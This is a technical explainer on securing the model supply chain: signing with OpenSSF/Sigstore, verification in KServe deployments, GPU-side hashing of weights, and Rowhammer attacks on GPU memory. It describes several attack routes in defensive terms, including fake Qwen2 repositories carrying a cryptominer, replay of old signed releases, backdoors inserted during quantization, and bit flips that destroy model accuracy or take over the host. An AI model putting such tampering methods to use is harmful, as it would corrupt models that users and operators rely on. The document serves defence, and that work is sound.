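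Somebody has to read the files that come from anyone else. A chat template is usually short enough to review by hand, unlike 70 billion weights. If the company downloads a stranger's GGUF conversion of a Meta model, an engineer can compare its template with the one Meta published and ask for an explanation of any difference.

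## Signing a model and checking the signature

The company can insist on Meta's signature only if publishers can sign a whole release and users have a tool to check the signature. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers a list of all the model's files. The publisher stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's files don't change and the format works for safetensors, pickle and GGUF.

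Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix and match signed files. An attacker could combine the weights from a new release with the chat template from an old one, and every signature would still be valid.

### From files to a signed bundle

OpenSSF's tool, `model_signing`, signs a model in five steps:

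1. Hash every file.
2. List each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. Put the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a common form for attestations, which also records what kind of claim the signer is making.
4. Sign the statement, and put the statement and signature together in a wrapper called a DSSE envelope.
5. Add the material needed for verification, such as a public key or certificate, and save everything as one JSON file, known as a Sigstore bundle, alongside the model.

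The tool can split very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. It can also combine the digests into a root digest, a single value for the whole model. Other supply-chain documents can refer to the model by this value, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

### Changing one byte

Suppose a model consists of three files that each contain a single letter. The manifest would hold these digests, shortened here to their first eight characters:

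| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| `weights` | a | `ca978112…` |
| `config` | b | `3e23e816…` |
| `template` | c | `2e7d2c03…` |

The publisher signs the model, and an attacker then changes the letter in `config` from b to d. When a user verifies the model, the tool first checks that the signature on the statement is valid and belongs to the signer the user named. Both checks pass because the attacker hasn't touched the bundle. The tool then hashes the files on disk. The digest of `config` is now `18ac3e73…`, which doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails.

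The attacker could also put the new digest in the manifest. The files would then match the manifest, but the signature check would fail because the publisher signed a different statement. If the attacker signs the new statement with another key, the signature is mathematically valid but comes from the wrong signer. To pass all three checks, the attacker needs the publisher's key or login.

In a similar test, Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, deleted `config.json`, and ran the check again. It failed with the error "Signature mismatch". The message is slightly misleading, because the signature still matched the manifest and only the files had changed.

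The paths in the manifest matter as much as the digests. If the attacker swaps the names of `config` and `template`, all three digests are still on the list. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, a change to an early version of the tool, Maruseac (2024) warned that a verifier that only looks up each file's digest can miss swapped, renamed or deleted files. The tool therefore builds a second manifest from the files on disk and compares the two in full, which also reveals added files.

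A publisher can leave files out of the signature, however. An example in *model_signing*, the reference documentation for Sigstore's tool, excludes `README.md`. An attacker could then rewrite that file to tell users to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. Leaving out a chat template is even more dangerous. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, publishers on open hubs rarely sign a complete release, because people treat templates and configuration files as code they can keep editing.

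### Key pairs, certificates and logins

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. OMS supports three main ways to establish who signed a model, and each requires a different attack to defeat.

| Method | What the user needs to know | What an attacker must steal or deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The publisher's public key | Steal the private key, or trick the user into accepting a false public key |
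| Certificate | The publisher's name and an authority to trust | Steal the private key, or deceive or compromise the authority |
| Keyless | The publisher's login identity and login provider | Take over the login, or compromise the login provider or Sigstore's certificate authority |

A key pair is the simplest method, but the publisher must keep the private key secret for years, and users must get the public key from somewhere they trust. A bare key has no expiry date, so a thief can keep signing models until users learn of the theft and stop accepting the key. The tool can use a key stored in a hardware device, which makes the key much harder to copy, but an attacker who controls the connected computer may still be able to sign with it.

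With a certificate, a third party confirms that a public key belongs to a named publisher, so users don't have to collect a key from every publisher. No third party vouches for a self-signed certificate, so it is no better evidence of who owns the key than the key alone.

Users also need a safe source for the certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells them to download the company's certificate from an NVIDIA server before verifying a model from its catalogue. An attacker who controlled both that server and the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

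The keyless method uses Sigstore, a set of free signing services for open-source software. It does involve a key, but only for a moment:

1. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the login.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new public key to the login identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
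3. The tool signs the statement with the matching private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them. The tool stores proof of the entry in the bundle.

There is no long-lived private key to steal, but anyone who takes over the publisher's account can sign as the publisher. For automated signing with GitHub Actions, the identity is a particular workflow file on a particular branch, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). An attacker who can edit that file may be able to sign without anyone's password.

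### What the public log adds

A thief with a stolen key can sign in secret, but misusing a Sigstore login to sign leaves a public record, so the real publisher can discover a signature it never made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name.

The log doesn't block the insider's signature, though. Users who check the model will find the signature valid until the company spots the entry and warns them. Sigstore therefore advises publishers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a tool for this.

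The log does not fully prevent split-view attacks, in which different people receive different versions of a model. Google (2025) makes the stronger claim that it does, so that "any user would get the exact same model". But a publisher, or someone who has taken over its login, can sign two different models and record both. Each user's check would pass, and only someone who compared the log entries would see that there were two.

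A company that doesn't want its signatures in a public log can run its own Sigstore services. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version of the tool, lets users register such a private service once and then receive its new keys automatically.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or login approved exactly these files under these names. With Sigstore, it also shows roughly when they signed. Anything more the user concludes about the model depends on what they know about the signer.

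A valid signature doesn't show that the signer made the model. NVIDIA's catalogue displays a "Signed" badge next to Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature is NVIDIA's. A company that downloads the model there can confirm that NVIDIA released the files, but it must trust NVIDIA to have copied Meta's files correctly.

A signature also does not show that the model is safe. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, describes the attack on the software company SolarWinds, where malicious code went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the same attack as an example of leaked signing keys. But the attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the software, so better protection for the key would not have stopped them.

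The Coalition recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication.

The Coalition also notes that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can sign claims about these, such as a test score. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, so users know which publisher to stop trusting if the claim turns out to be false.

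### The fake Qwen2 models

In autumn 2026, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. Most of the repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The campaign targeted people who run models on GPU servers, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by October 28. It contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

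The script ran if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog didn't flag it. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days, and a copy of the main one was still online when Antipov wrote. The downloads don't show how many servers the attacker infected. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker earned about $5,000.

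The attacker could have signed all of these repositories, since the keyless method requires only an ordinary Google or GitHub account. The signature would have correctly shown that the account's owner approved the script, and verification would have succeeded for a user who copied the expected identity from the repository's own page.

Signing helps against an impostor only if the user learns the real publisher's identity from a separate source. For example, IBM signs its Granite models with an IBM email address through its own login service. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users which address to expect, so a fake Granite model signed from a Gmail account would fail a check against that address. For Qwen2, the user would need to know which identity Alibaba signs with, if it signs at all.

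Impostors also copy the pages where users might look for this information. The password-stealing repository from spring 2026 imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, and HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word. If the original had included instructions for checking a signature, the attacker could have copied those too and changed only the signer's identity.

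### Old releases with valid signatures

Suppose a publisher discovers that a chat template leaks the system's instructions and releases a corrected version. An attacker who can tamper with the download sends the user the old files with their original signature. The signature is genuine and the files match the manifest, so verification succeeds. This replay attack rolls the user back to a version with a known flaw.

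Short-lived certificates limit when somebody can create a signature, but according to Sigstore, users can still verify that signature after the certificate expires. Otherwise, models signed this way would become unverifiable soon after their release.

The user therefore has to know which version to expect. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, written for the company's ready-made serving software, takes as its example the Llama 3.1 70B model that the support company uses. To find the right version, the user must look in a file inside the software package, where it has the label `bf16-tool-calling-fix`. The label suggests that an earlier version had a fault. If NVIDIA also signed that earlier version, its signature is still valid.

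The company can protect itself by recording the root digest of the release it has approved and rejecting anything else. It would have to update the record with each new release. A rule that accepts any model with NVIDIA's signature would be easier to maintain but would let an old version through.

### Signatures on converted models

A third party that quantizes a model can sign its copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the signature doesn't link the copy to the original weights. Someone could insert a backdoor during conversion and still produce a valid signature for the result.

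A user could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a usable file. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings, so nobody could reliably repeat the conversion from the published information.

For each small block of weights, converters search for the scale that gives the least error. Compilers may round intermediate results differently, which can change the chosen scale and therefore the stored bytes.

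The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. The model cards didn't give enough information to reproduce any of the files in the popular four-bit format the researchers tested. After they worked out the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, how many bits each tensor received, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. One compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06%.

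So most of these popular files could probably be reproduced if publishers recorded a few more details. But four repositories are a small sample, and an older release the researchers tried did not match. Even an exact match would show only that nobody tampered with the conversion, and any backdoor in the original weights would remain.

### Who signs models

In 2023, Google proposed building signing and verification into the functions that frameworks use to save and load models, having hubs display a badge on signed models, and making signing practical for large language models. The third proposal has progressed the most. Version 1.0 of `model_signing` came out on April 4, 2025, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and format.

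The software has been slow to mature. Version 1.1.1, from October 2025, was still labeled "alpha", and Sigstore's documentation still described that version in June 2026. IBM calls its signatures an experimental feature.

| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Has signed its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and shows a badge |
| IBM | Signs Granite models under an IBM identity |
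| Kaggle, Google's hub | Tested automatic signing on upload in 2025 |
| Hugging Face | Had no signing of its own in December 2025 |

NVIDIA's programme is the largest of these. Its serving software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, which are digests used to detect damaged or altered files. To verify the signature, however, the user must download the model, signature and certificate and run the tool by hand.

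In the Kaggle experiment, the hub signed each model during upload with the uploader's identity, and publishers used the same upload tools as before. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but then calls the work a prototype, and Pearcy, writing the same month, also says Google was still prototyping it. Signing on upload can't reveal changes made to the files before they reached the hub.

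A publisher on Hugging Face can upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion among the tool's developers, ralphbean said that the hub had no feature for signing models. The developers hoped to persuade Hugging Face to add one. Hugging Face does support an older kind of signature on individual changes to a repository and marks them as verified or unverified. But in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user who wanted to check these signatures independently was told that the hub doesn't publish its users' public keys, so users have to rely on the hub's own check.

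### Why frameworks don't check signatures by default

No major framework appears to verify model signatures by default in late 2026. The ordinary loading functions in PyTorch, Keras and Transformers do not let users specify the signer they expect. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a July study of how servers fetch models, found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models but that checking the signatures on download is still manual. Google's 2023 goal of building the check into loading has not been met.

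Signing is much easier to automate than verification. Sigstore describes a possible integration in which the framework signs the model in the background when a developer calls `model.save()`. This could work because the framework can prompt the developer to log in. A loading function, however, cannot determine whom the user trusts. Sigstore provides default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, on the grounds that "there are no sensible defaults that can be used".

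A framework could accept any valid signature, but then the fake Qwen2 models would pass. It could also record who signed a model when the user first loads it, and warn the user if the signer later changes. That would catch some tampering with a model already in use, but not an impostor whom the user trusted from the start. If hubs published a confirmed signing identity for each organisation, a framework could check signatures against it, but users would then depend on the hub to confirm the right identities.

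A company can avoid the problem by choosing a single signer for its own servers. ralphbean outlines a procedure in which a security team downloads a model, checks any signatures from the publisher, and adds its own before copying the model to an internal store. The servers then need to recognise only the security team's identity, whether the model came from Meta, IBM or an unknown publisher. The team can sign its own fine-tuned and quantized versions in the same way. Its old signatures remain valid, so the servers still need a record of which release is current.

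## Checking a model at the moment of deployment

The security team's signature helps only if the servers reject any model without it. That rule is hard to enforce because a serving platform often fetches the weights after approving the program that will use them.

KServe, an open-source platform for serving models, normally works this way. It runs on Kubernetes, which manages software across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes starts programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers. Every container comes from a container image, a package with a program and the files it needs. To deploy the support assistant, an engineer would submit a short specification with an address for the model, such as an `hf://` address for Hugging Face or an `s3://` address for Amazon's storage service. Deployment then takes five steps:

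1. KServe turns the specification into a pod and adds a start-up container, the storage initializer.
2. Kubernetes decides whether to admit the pod to the cluster.
3. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a machine, which downloads the container images.
4. The storage initializer downloads the model into a folder that the pod's containers share, and exits.
5. The serving program starts and loads the weights from that folder.

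### What an admission check can see

A company can make step 2 stricter by installing an admission controller such as Kyverno, whose *ImageValidatingPolicy* verifies the signatures on a pod's container images. If an image's address includes its digest, the machine that downloads the image in step 3 accepts only bytes that match the digest, so the image that runs is the one Kyverno verified.

A model's address usually doesn't include a digest. In step 2, the address is only text that Kubernetes will pass to the storage initializer, and the weights don't arrive until step 4. An admission controller could verify the current version of the model, but somebody could replace the files before the download begins.

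One solution is to package the model as a container image too. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, by the KServe contributor Georgii Kliukovkin, compares four ways of delivering a model.

| Delivery path | What downloads the weights | Can an admission check cover them? | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files (`s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://`) | Storage initializer | No | The usual method |
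| Modelcar (`oci://`) | Kubernetes | Yes | Available |
| Image volume (`oci+native://`) | Kubernetes | Yes | Merged into KServe |
| Image fetched by KServe (`oci+fetch://`) | Storage initializer | No | Under review |

A modelcar is a second container that runs beside the server and shares its files with it. With an image volume, Kubernetes mounts the image directly into the pod, so the server can read the image's files without a second container (Kubernetes, *KEP-4639*). Image volumes became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, and older clusters may not support them.

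The last path in the table is for those older clusters. It uses the same packaged model as the other two image paths, but the storage initializer downloads it after admission. A company's image checks don't cover this path, though it would be easy to assume they do.

In July, admission controllers still needed special configuration to find the images that a pod mounts as volumes. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows that Kyverno 1.19.1 can now check them. Mikhalev's policy requires the weights to come from an internal registry, with a digest in the address and a signature from the operator's key. He tests it daily with seven pods. In an October run, Kyverno admitted the one acceptable model and refused models that were unsigned or signed with someone else's key. It also refused a correctly signed model because its bill of materials, a signed list of the package's contents, gave a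 licence that the site did not allow. This is one engineer's test of his own configuration, but it shows that the method works with released software.

An admission controller also may not cover the whole cluster. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes one that by default checks only namespaces (sections of a cluster) that have opted in. If the company's engineers put the assistant in a new namespace and forgot to opt that namespace in, the assistant would start without being checked.

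### Faster restarts with packaged models

Companies may adopt image volumes for their speed, as many developers did with safetensors. Kliukovkin timed three of the four paths, leaving out `oci+fetch://`, on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB (about 131 MB) per second. The model files were 2, 14 and 140 GB, and the largest matched the size of the support company's original download. They contained mostly random data and a tiny working model, since only their size affected the download.

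A new server using an image volume gave its first answer in 11.7 seconds when the machine had already downloaded the 140 GB image. A new server using ordinary files took 40.7 minutes, because KServe downloads them again for every new pod. The comparison did not include KServe's optional cache for ordinary files.

The first download of the image took 76 minutes, compared with 39 for ordinary files. Kubernetes' container software writes the whole image to disk and then unpacks it, so the data passes over the disk twice. Image volumes therefore suit a service that often adds and removes servers on the same machines, but they have little speed advantage for a single server that rarely restarts.

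### Checking the download itself

For models that remain ordinary files, Kliukovkin proposed that the storage initializer, which is the only part of KServe that handles every byte of the download, verify them before the server starts. The proposal offers two kinds of check, which a company can use separately or together.

With digest pinning, the engineer writes the expected digest of the model's manifest into the specification, and the storage initializer compares that digest with the digest of the manifest it downloads. An attacker who controls the storage can change the files but not the expected digest, which is kept elsewhere.

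With signature enforcement, operators don't have to update the digest for each release. The specification names an accepted signer, and the storage initializer checks an OMS signature. But if the company's security team signed both the support assistant and an experimental model, an attacker could swap one for the other. The proposal therefore adds a check of the model's name and, where possible, its version. How to stop an attacker from supplying an old release is still an open question.

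Neither check helps if the attacker can edit the specification, because they could change the digest or the signer along with the model. The company has to separately control who can edit the specification.

### When verification fails

The proposal has two modes for handling a failed check. In enforce mode, the storage initializer exits with an error and the server never starts. In warn mode, the server starts anyway, and KServe records the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric.

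Enforce mode fails closed, meaning it blocks the server if the files are wrong or if it can't complete the check. A missing signature must count as a failure, since an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature next to it. The check must also fail if the verifier crashes or can't reach a service it needs.

Failing closed lets anyone who can write to the storage cause a denial of service, because changing one byte stops every new server from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this as the right trade-off. The attacker gains little extra power, since someone with that access could usually delete the model anyway.

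Accidental failures may be a bigger problem in practice. If the check depends on Sigstore's public services and they are unreachable, the company can't start new servers, even though nobody has tampered with the model. Servers already running would continue, but the company couldn't replace one that failed or add more at a busy time. It could avoid this dependence by using its own key.

Warn mode offers no protection, since a malicious model can answer customers before anyone reads the warning. Kliukovkin intends it as a temporary setting for companies to find out which of their existing models would fail. Administrators could then turn on enforcement one namespace at a time. Only people with authority over the whole cluster could override the default, so a team couldn't exempt itself.

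### What KServe has adopted

By July 2026, KServe had merged image volumes, but digest and signature checks on downloaded model files were still only proposed. KServe does not appear to have announced either check since then. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists the main changes in the April release, and neither check is among them.

However, KServe's developers had already accepted a related feature, which lets the storage initializer decrypt a model inside a trusted execution environment at the point where the proposed checks would run. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, because the developers have agreed that the storage initializer is a suitable place for a security function.

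A company doesn't have to wait for them. KServe's *Storage Containers* explains how to replace the standard storage initializer with a custom container for chosen types of address. The support company could write a container that checks its security team's signature, but it would then have to maintain that code itself.

### The cost of hashing 140 GB

Engineers would be tempted to turn off a check that delayed every new server by many minutes, so Kliukovkin compared two ways of hashing a model. Both were tested on the same cloud machine, which also ran the storage service holding the files. One method hashed the data as it arrived, and the other read the files again after the download finished.

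| | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download only | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

For the 140 GB model, hashing during the download changed the total time by less than 0.1%. The median was slightly shorter than without hashing, so any slowdown was too small to measure. Hashing in a separate pass after the download added 53.4%, or almost 20 minutes.

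Reading from disk slowed the check more than hashing did. After the 14 GB download, the files fit in the machine's memory, and the second pass took 13 seconds, or about 1 GB per second. The 140 GB model didn't fit in 32 GB of memory, so the machine had to read it back from disk at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit.

The 53.4% figure depends heavily on this hardware. The download ran at about half the disk's speed, probably because the storage service was reading the files from the same disk that the storage initializer was writing them to. With faster disks or a slower network, a second pass would add a smaller percentage to the total time.

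Hashing during the download can also add time. A single processor core hashing 1 GB per second easily keeps up with a disk that is almost eight times slower, but with a fast network and fast disks, data could arrive faster than the core can hash it. The storage initializer would then need to hash several files or pieces in parallel.

The results come from a single machine, and Kliukovkin wrote both the proposal and the new delivery paths he tested. He published the data and test programs so that others can repeat the work. The benchmark measured hashing but not signature verification. Verification should take about the same time for a model of any size, but requests to outside services can delay it.

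### The model validation operator

A company can also add a verifier that is separate from the serving platform. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator, which watches for new pods with a particular label. When it finds one, it adds a start-up container that checks the model's OMS signature against an identity the company has chosen. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start.

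The operator works with any serving program, but it covers less than a check inside KServe would:

- It ignores pods without the label, and adding the label to a pod that already exists has no effect until Kubernetes creates the pod again. A forgotten label therefore means no check and no error.
- It can verify only models on a storage volume attached to the pod. It doesn't understand KServe's model addresses or take part in the download.
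- It checks signatures but can't pin a digest.

The operator also can't hash files as they arrive, because it reads them from disk afterward. For a large model on a slow disk, the delay could be similar to the 20 minutes in Kliukovkin's test.

Sigstore announced the operator as an early proof of concept. The operator supported only one set of verification rules per namespace, and Sigstore planned to add support for packaged models and checks at admission. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list the operator as a preview that the company does not recommend for production.

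### Changes after the check

Whichever tool performs the check, the verified files sit in a folder until the server reads them. In KServe's usual arrangement, the server can't write to this folder, but another container in the same pod or an administrator with permission to run commands inside the pod might be able to. Kliukovkin's proposal assumes that all of these are trustworthy.

The risk is greater when several pods share a storage volume. KServe can serve models from such volumes, according to its documentation. A pod that can write to the volume can change the model after another pod has checked it. The validation operator has an experimental mode that keeps checking the files while the server runs, which would shorten the time an attacker has but not remove it.

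A change on disk doesn't normally affect weights that the server has already copied into memory. It takes effect when the server reloads them, which can happen without a new check. If only the serving program crashes, Kubernetes restarts that container and leaves the rest of the pod in place, so the storage initializer doesn't run again. An attacker who could alter the folder would therefore only need to make the server crash. Deleting the whole pod is safer because its replacement goes through every start-up step.

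Stored copies create a similar problem. To save time, a platform might save the result of verifying a model and skip the check for the next server. It must store that result under the model's digest, because the files at an address can change. The KServe release in April added a cache for individual namespaces to the existing one for a whole cluster. In Spolti's examples, both caches download a Llama model from a Hugging Face address that doesn't specify a version.

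Container images have the same weakness if their address uses a tag, a readable label such as `1.0`, instead of a digest. According to KServe's modelcar instructions, a machine reuses its stored copy for a tag like `1.0` but downloads the image again for `latest`. If somebody moved the `1.0` tag to a different model, machines with the old copy would keep serving it while new machines downloaded the replacement, so customers could get answers from two different models under one name.

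A pinned digest prevents this, but it can cause outages when the model comes straight from a hub. If the publisher updates the repository and the address points to the newest version, the files no longer match the digest and new servers can't start. Kliukovkin acknowledges that his proposal doesn't yet handle this well. The support company can avoid the problem by serving the model from its internal store, where the files change only when the security team approves a new release.

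## Protecting weights in accelerator memory

A file check covers only the weights on disk, even if it runs just before the server starts. The server copies the weights into the GPU's memory and may use that copy for weeks. During that time, a fault in the memory chips, another customer's program on the same GPU or other code in the serving process can change a weight, and a file check won't detect the change.

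Weights can also change on the way to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that the CPU usually hashes the weights, which leaves a gap between the check and their arrival on the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect can move data straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi's tool, Sentry, therefore hashes the weights on the GPU once they have loaded.

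### Hashing four blocks in parallel

An ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 processes its input in order. Suppose a model consists of four blocks, A to D. The function mixes A into a fixed starting value, mixes B into the result, and continues until it has processed D. It can't start on C before it has finished B, so almost all of the thousands of small processors in a GPU would be idle.

A Merkle tree removes most of this waiting:

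1. Hash A, B, C and D separately, all at the same time.
2. Hash the digests of A and B together, and at the same time hash those of C and D together.
3. Hash the two results together to get the root, which is the digest of the whole model.

Sentry uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, so a 140 GB model would have about 17 million of them. Combining their digests in pairs takes only 25 rounds. The tree also reduces the hashing needed for an update. If C changes, the program rehashes C, its pair with D, and the root, and reuses the stored result for A and B.

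Lattice hashing replaces the tree with addition. It treats each block's digest as a list of numbers and adds the lists position by position, modulo a fixed number *q*. In Sentry, *q* is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and each digest contains 32 numbers. With made-up digests of just one number each, the four blocks might give:

| Block | Digest | Running total modulo 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 50,000 |
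| B | 30,000 | 14,464 |
| C | 12,000 | 26,464 |
| D | 7,000 | 33,464 |

If C changes and its new digest is 20,000, the program subtracts 12,000 from the total and adds 20,000, which gives 41,464. It doesn't need the other blocks or their digests, however large the model is.

Addition gives the same total in any order, so an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the total. To prevent this, Sentry includes each block's position in the data it hashes.

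The order of the training data doesn't matter to the check, which is useful because training programs shuffle their examples and often mix several sources. Sentry keeps a running total for each source and compares it with the digest that the source signed. The total is complete only after the program has gone through the whole dataset, so the model may already have trained on altered examples by the time the check fails.

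### Where the 269-fold speedup comes from

Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. For comparison, they ran Sigstore's method with Python's standard hashing library on a 64-core AMD processor.

| Task | Speedup over the CPU |
|---|---|
| Hashing GPT-2 XL with SHA3 | 269 times |
| Hashing models with SHA-256 | 1.1 to 30 times |
| Time-critical steps of checking a dataset | Up to 180 times |
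| Whole data pipeline, images | Up to 27 times |
| Whole data pipeline, text | Up to 10 times |

The gain is much smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The CPU baseline also hashed each model as one stream, which would have left most of the 64 cores idle. A CPU program that hashed pieces in parallel, as OpenSSF's signing tool can, would narrow the gap further. CPU hashing also adds almost no time when the download is the bottleneck, as in the KServe benchmark. Sentry's advantage is greatest when the weights arrive quickly or bypass the CPU.

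The largest model tested, GPT-2 XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB. PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, and copying them into one continuous block before hashing would need another 8.6 GB. Sentry's best method uses a lookup table to hash each layer in place and needs only 54 MB extra. The saving matters for a 70-billion-parameter model, which may leave little memory free.

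Sentry's signed statement has the same structure as an OMS signature, but its Merkle and lattice digests differ from ordinary file digests, so a publisher would have to sign them specially. Sentry also assumes that the user's machine is secure and that any tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU. Repeating the check during service could detect later changes, but the model might give wrong answers before the next check.

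Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose a similar design, also using Merkle trees, that would work on GPUs from several makers. The check would run inside a trusted execution environment so that the hardware could attest to the result. They list GPU hashing and PyTorch integration as available now. Hardware attestation and protection of the check itself depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending the trusted execution environment to a GPU.

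The goal of verifying each gigabyte in under a millisecond may be optimistic, because it would require reading more than 1,000 GB per second and the A6000's memory can deliver only 768.

### Changing a model with one bit

The A6000 was the first discrete graphics card on which researchers carried out a Rowhammer attack. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tightly packed rows. In this attack, a program reads one row so often that charge leaks from nearby rows, and a bit can flip before the chip's regular refresh restores the charge. The program doesn't need permission to access the data it changes.

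Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked, with error correction off. They used some of the flips against a PyTorch program sharing the GPU with the attacker. The attacker found a location in its own memory where a bit could be flipped, then released that memory. The memory manager immediately gave the space to the victim, which stored its weights there.

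The damage depends on which bit flips. The models stored weights as 16-bit numbers, in which five bits hold the exponent, or scale. Turning the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip ruined all five image classifiers:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% |
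| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. The attacker rarely needed all 50. After eight attempts, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average. Two other flips, of less important bits, had almost no effect. The tests didn't include language models, so the results don't show how much one flip would harm the support assistant.

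Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit. It blocked this attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. It was off by default on cards like the A6000. The same attack flipped no bits on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory.

### Attacks that get past error correction

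Later attacks found many more weak bits in the A6000's memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the numbers with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per GB | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Full control of the host computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Full control of the host computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Full control of the host computer |
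| GPUThor | 114,488 | Full control of the host computer, even with ECC on |

The attacks that took over the computer changed the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. An attacker with full control of the computer can rewrite any weight or replace the program that serves the model.

The GPU's ECC protects data in groups of 16 bytes. It corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but three flips can look the same as one, and ECC then changes the wrong bit. GPUThor caused so many flips that several sometimes landed in the same group. In four sections of the A6000's memory, it produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that ECC didn't detect.

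Each detected error crashed the GPU, which stayed down until someone reset it. The attacker could cause about one crash an hour. The GPU kept running for around 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, which was enough time for the attacker to take over the host if its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. The undetected error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

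NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defence. In August 2026 it published new guidance, which OSG (2026), a network that shares computers for research, passed on to its members. NVIDIA now advises using ECC together with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters more. A driver update can't fully fix the problem, and monitoring has limits because the GPU's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand.

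GPUThor worked on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) but produced no bit flips on the newer cards or data-centre memory that the researchers tested. A different access pattern might still work on those products. The support company's four-bit model, at about 35 GB, would fit on a single A6000. If the company rents one, it should make sure no other customers share the card.

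### Code in the same process

Code that already runs inside the serving program can change the weights without Rowhammer. PyTorch stores weights as ordinary tensors, and any Python code in the same process can assign new values to them, just as training code does. A malicious dependency or a custom model script could therefore alter the weights after every file check has passed.

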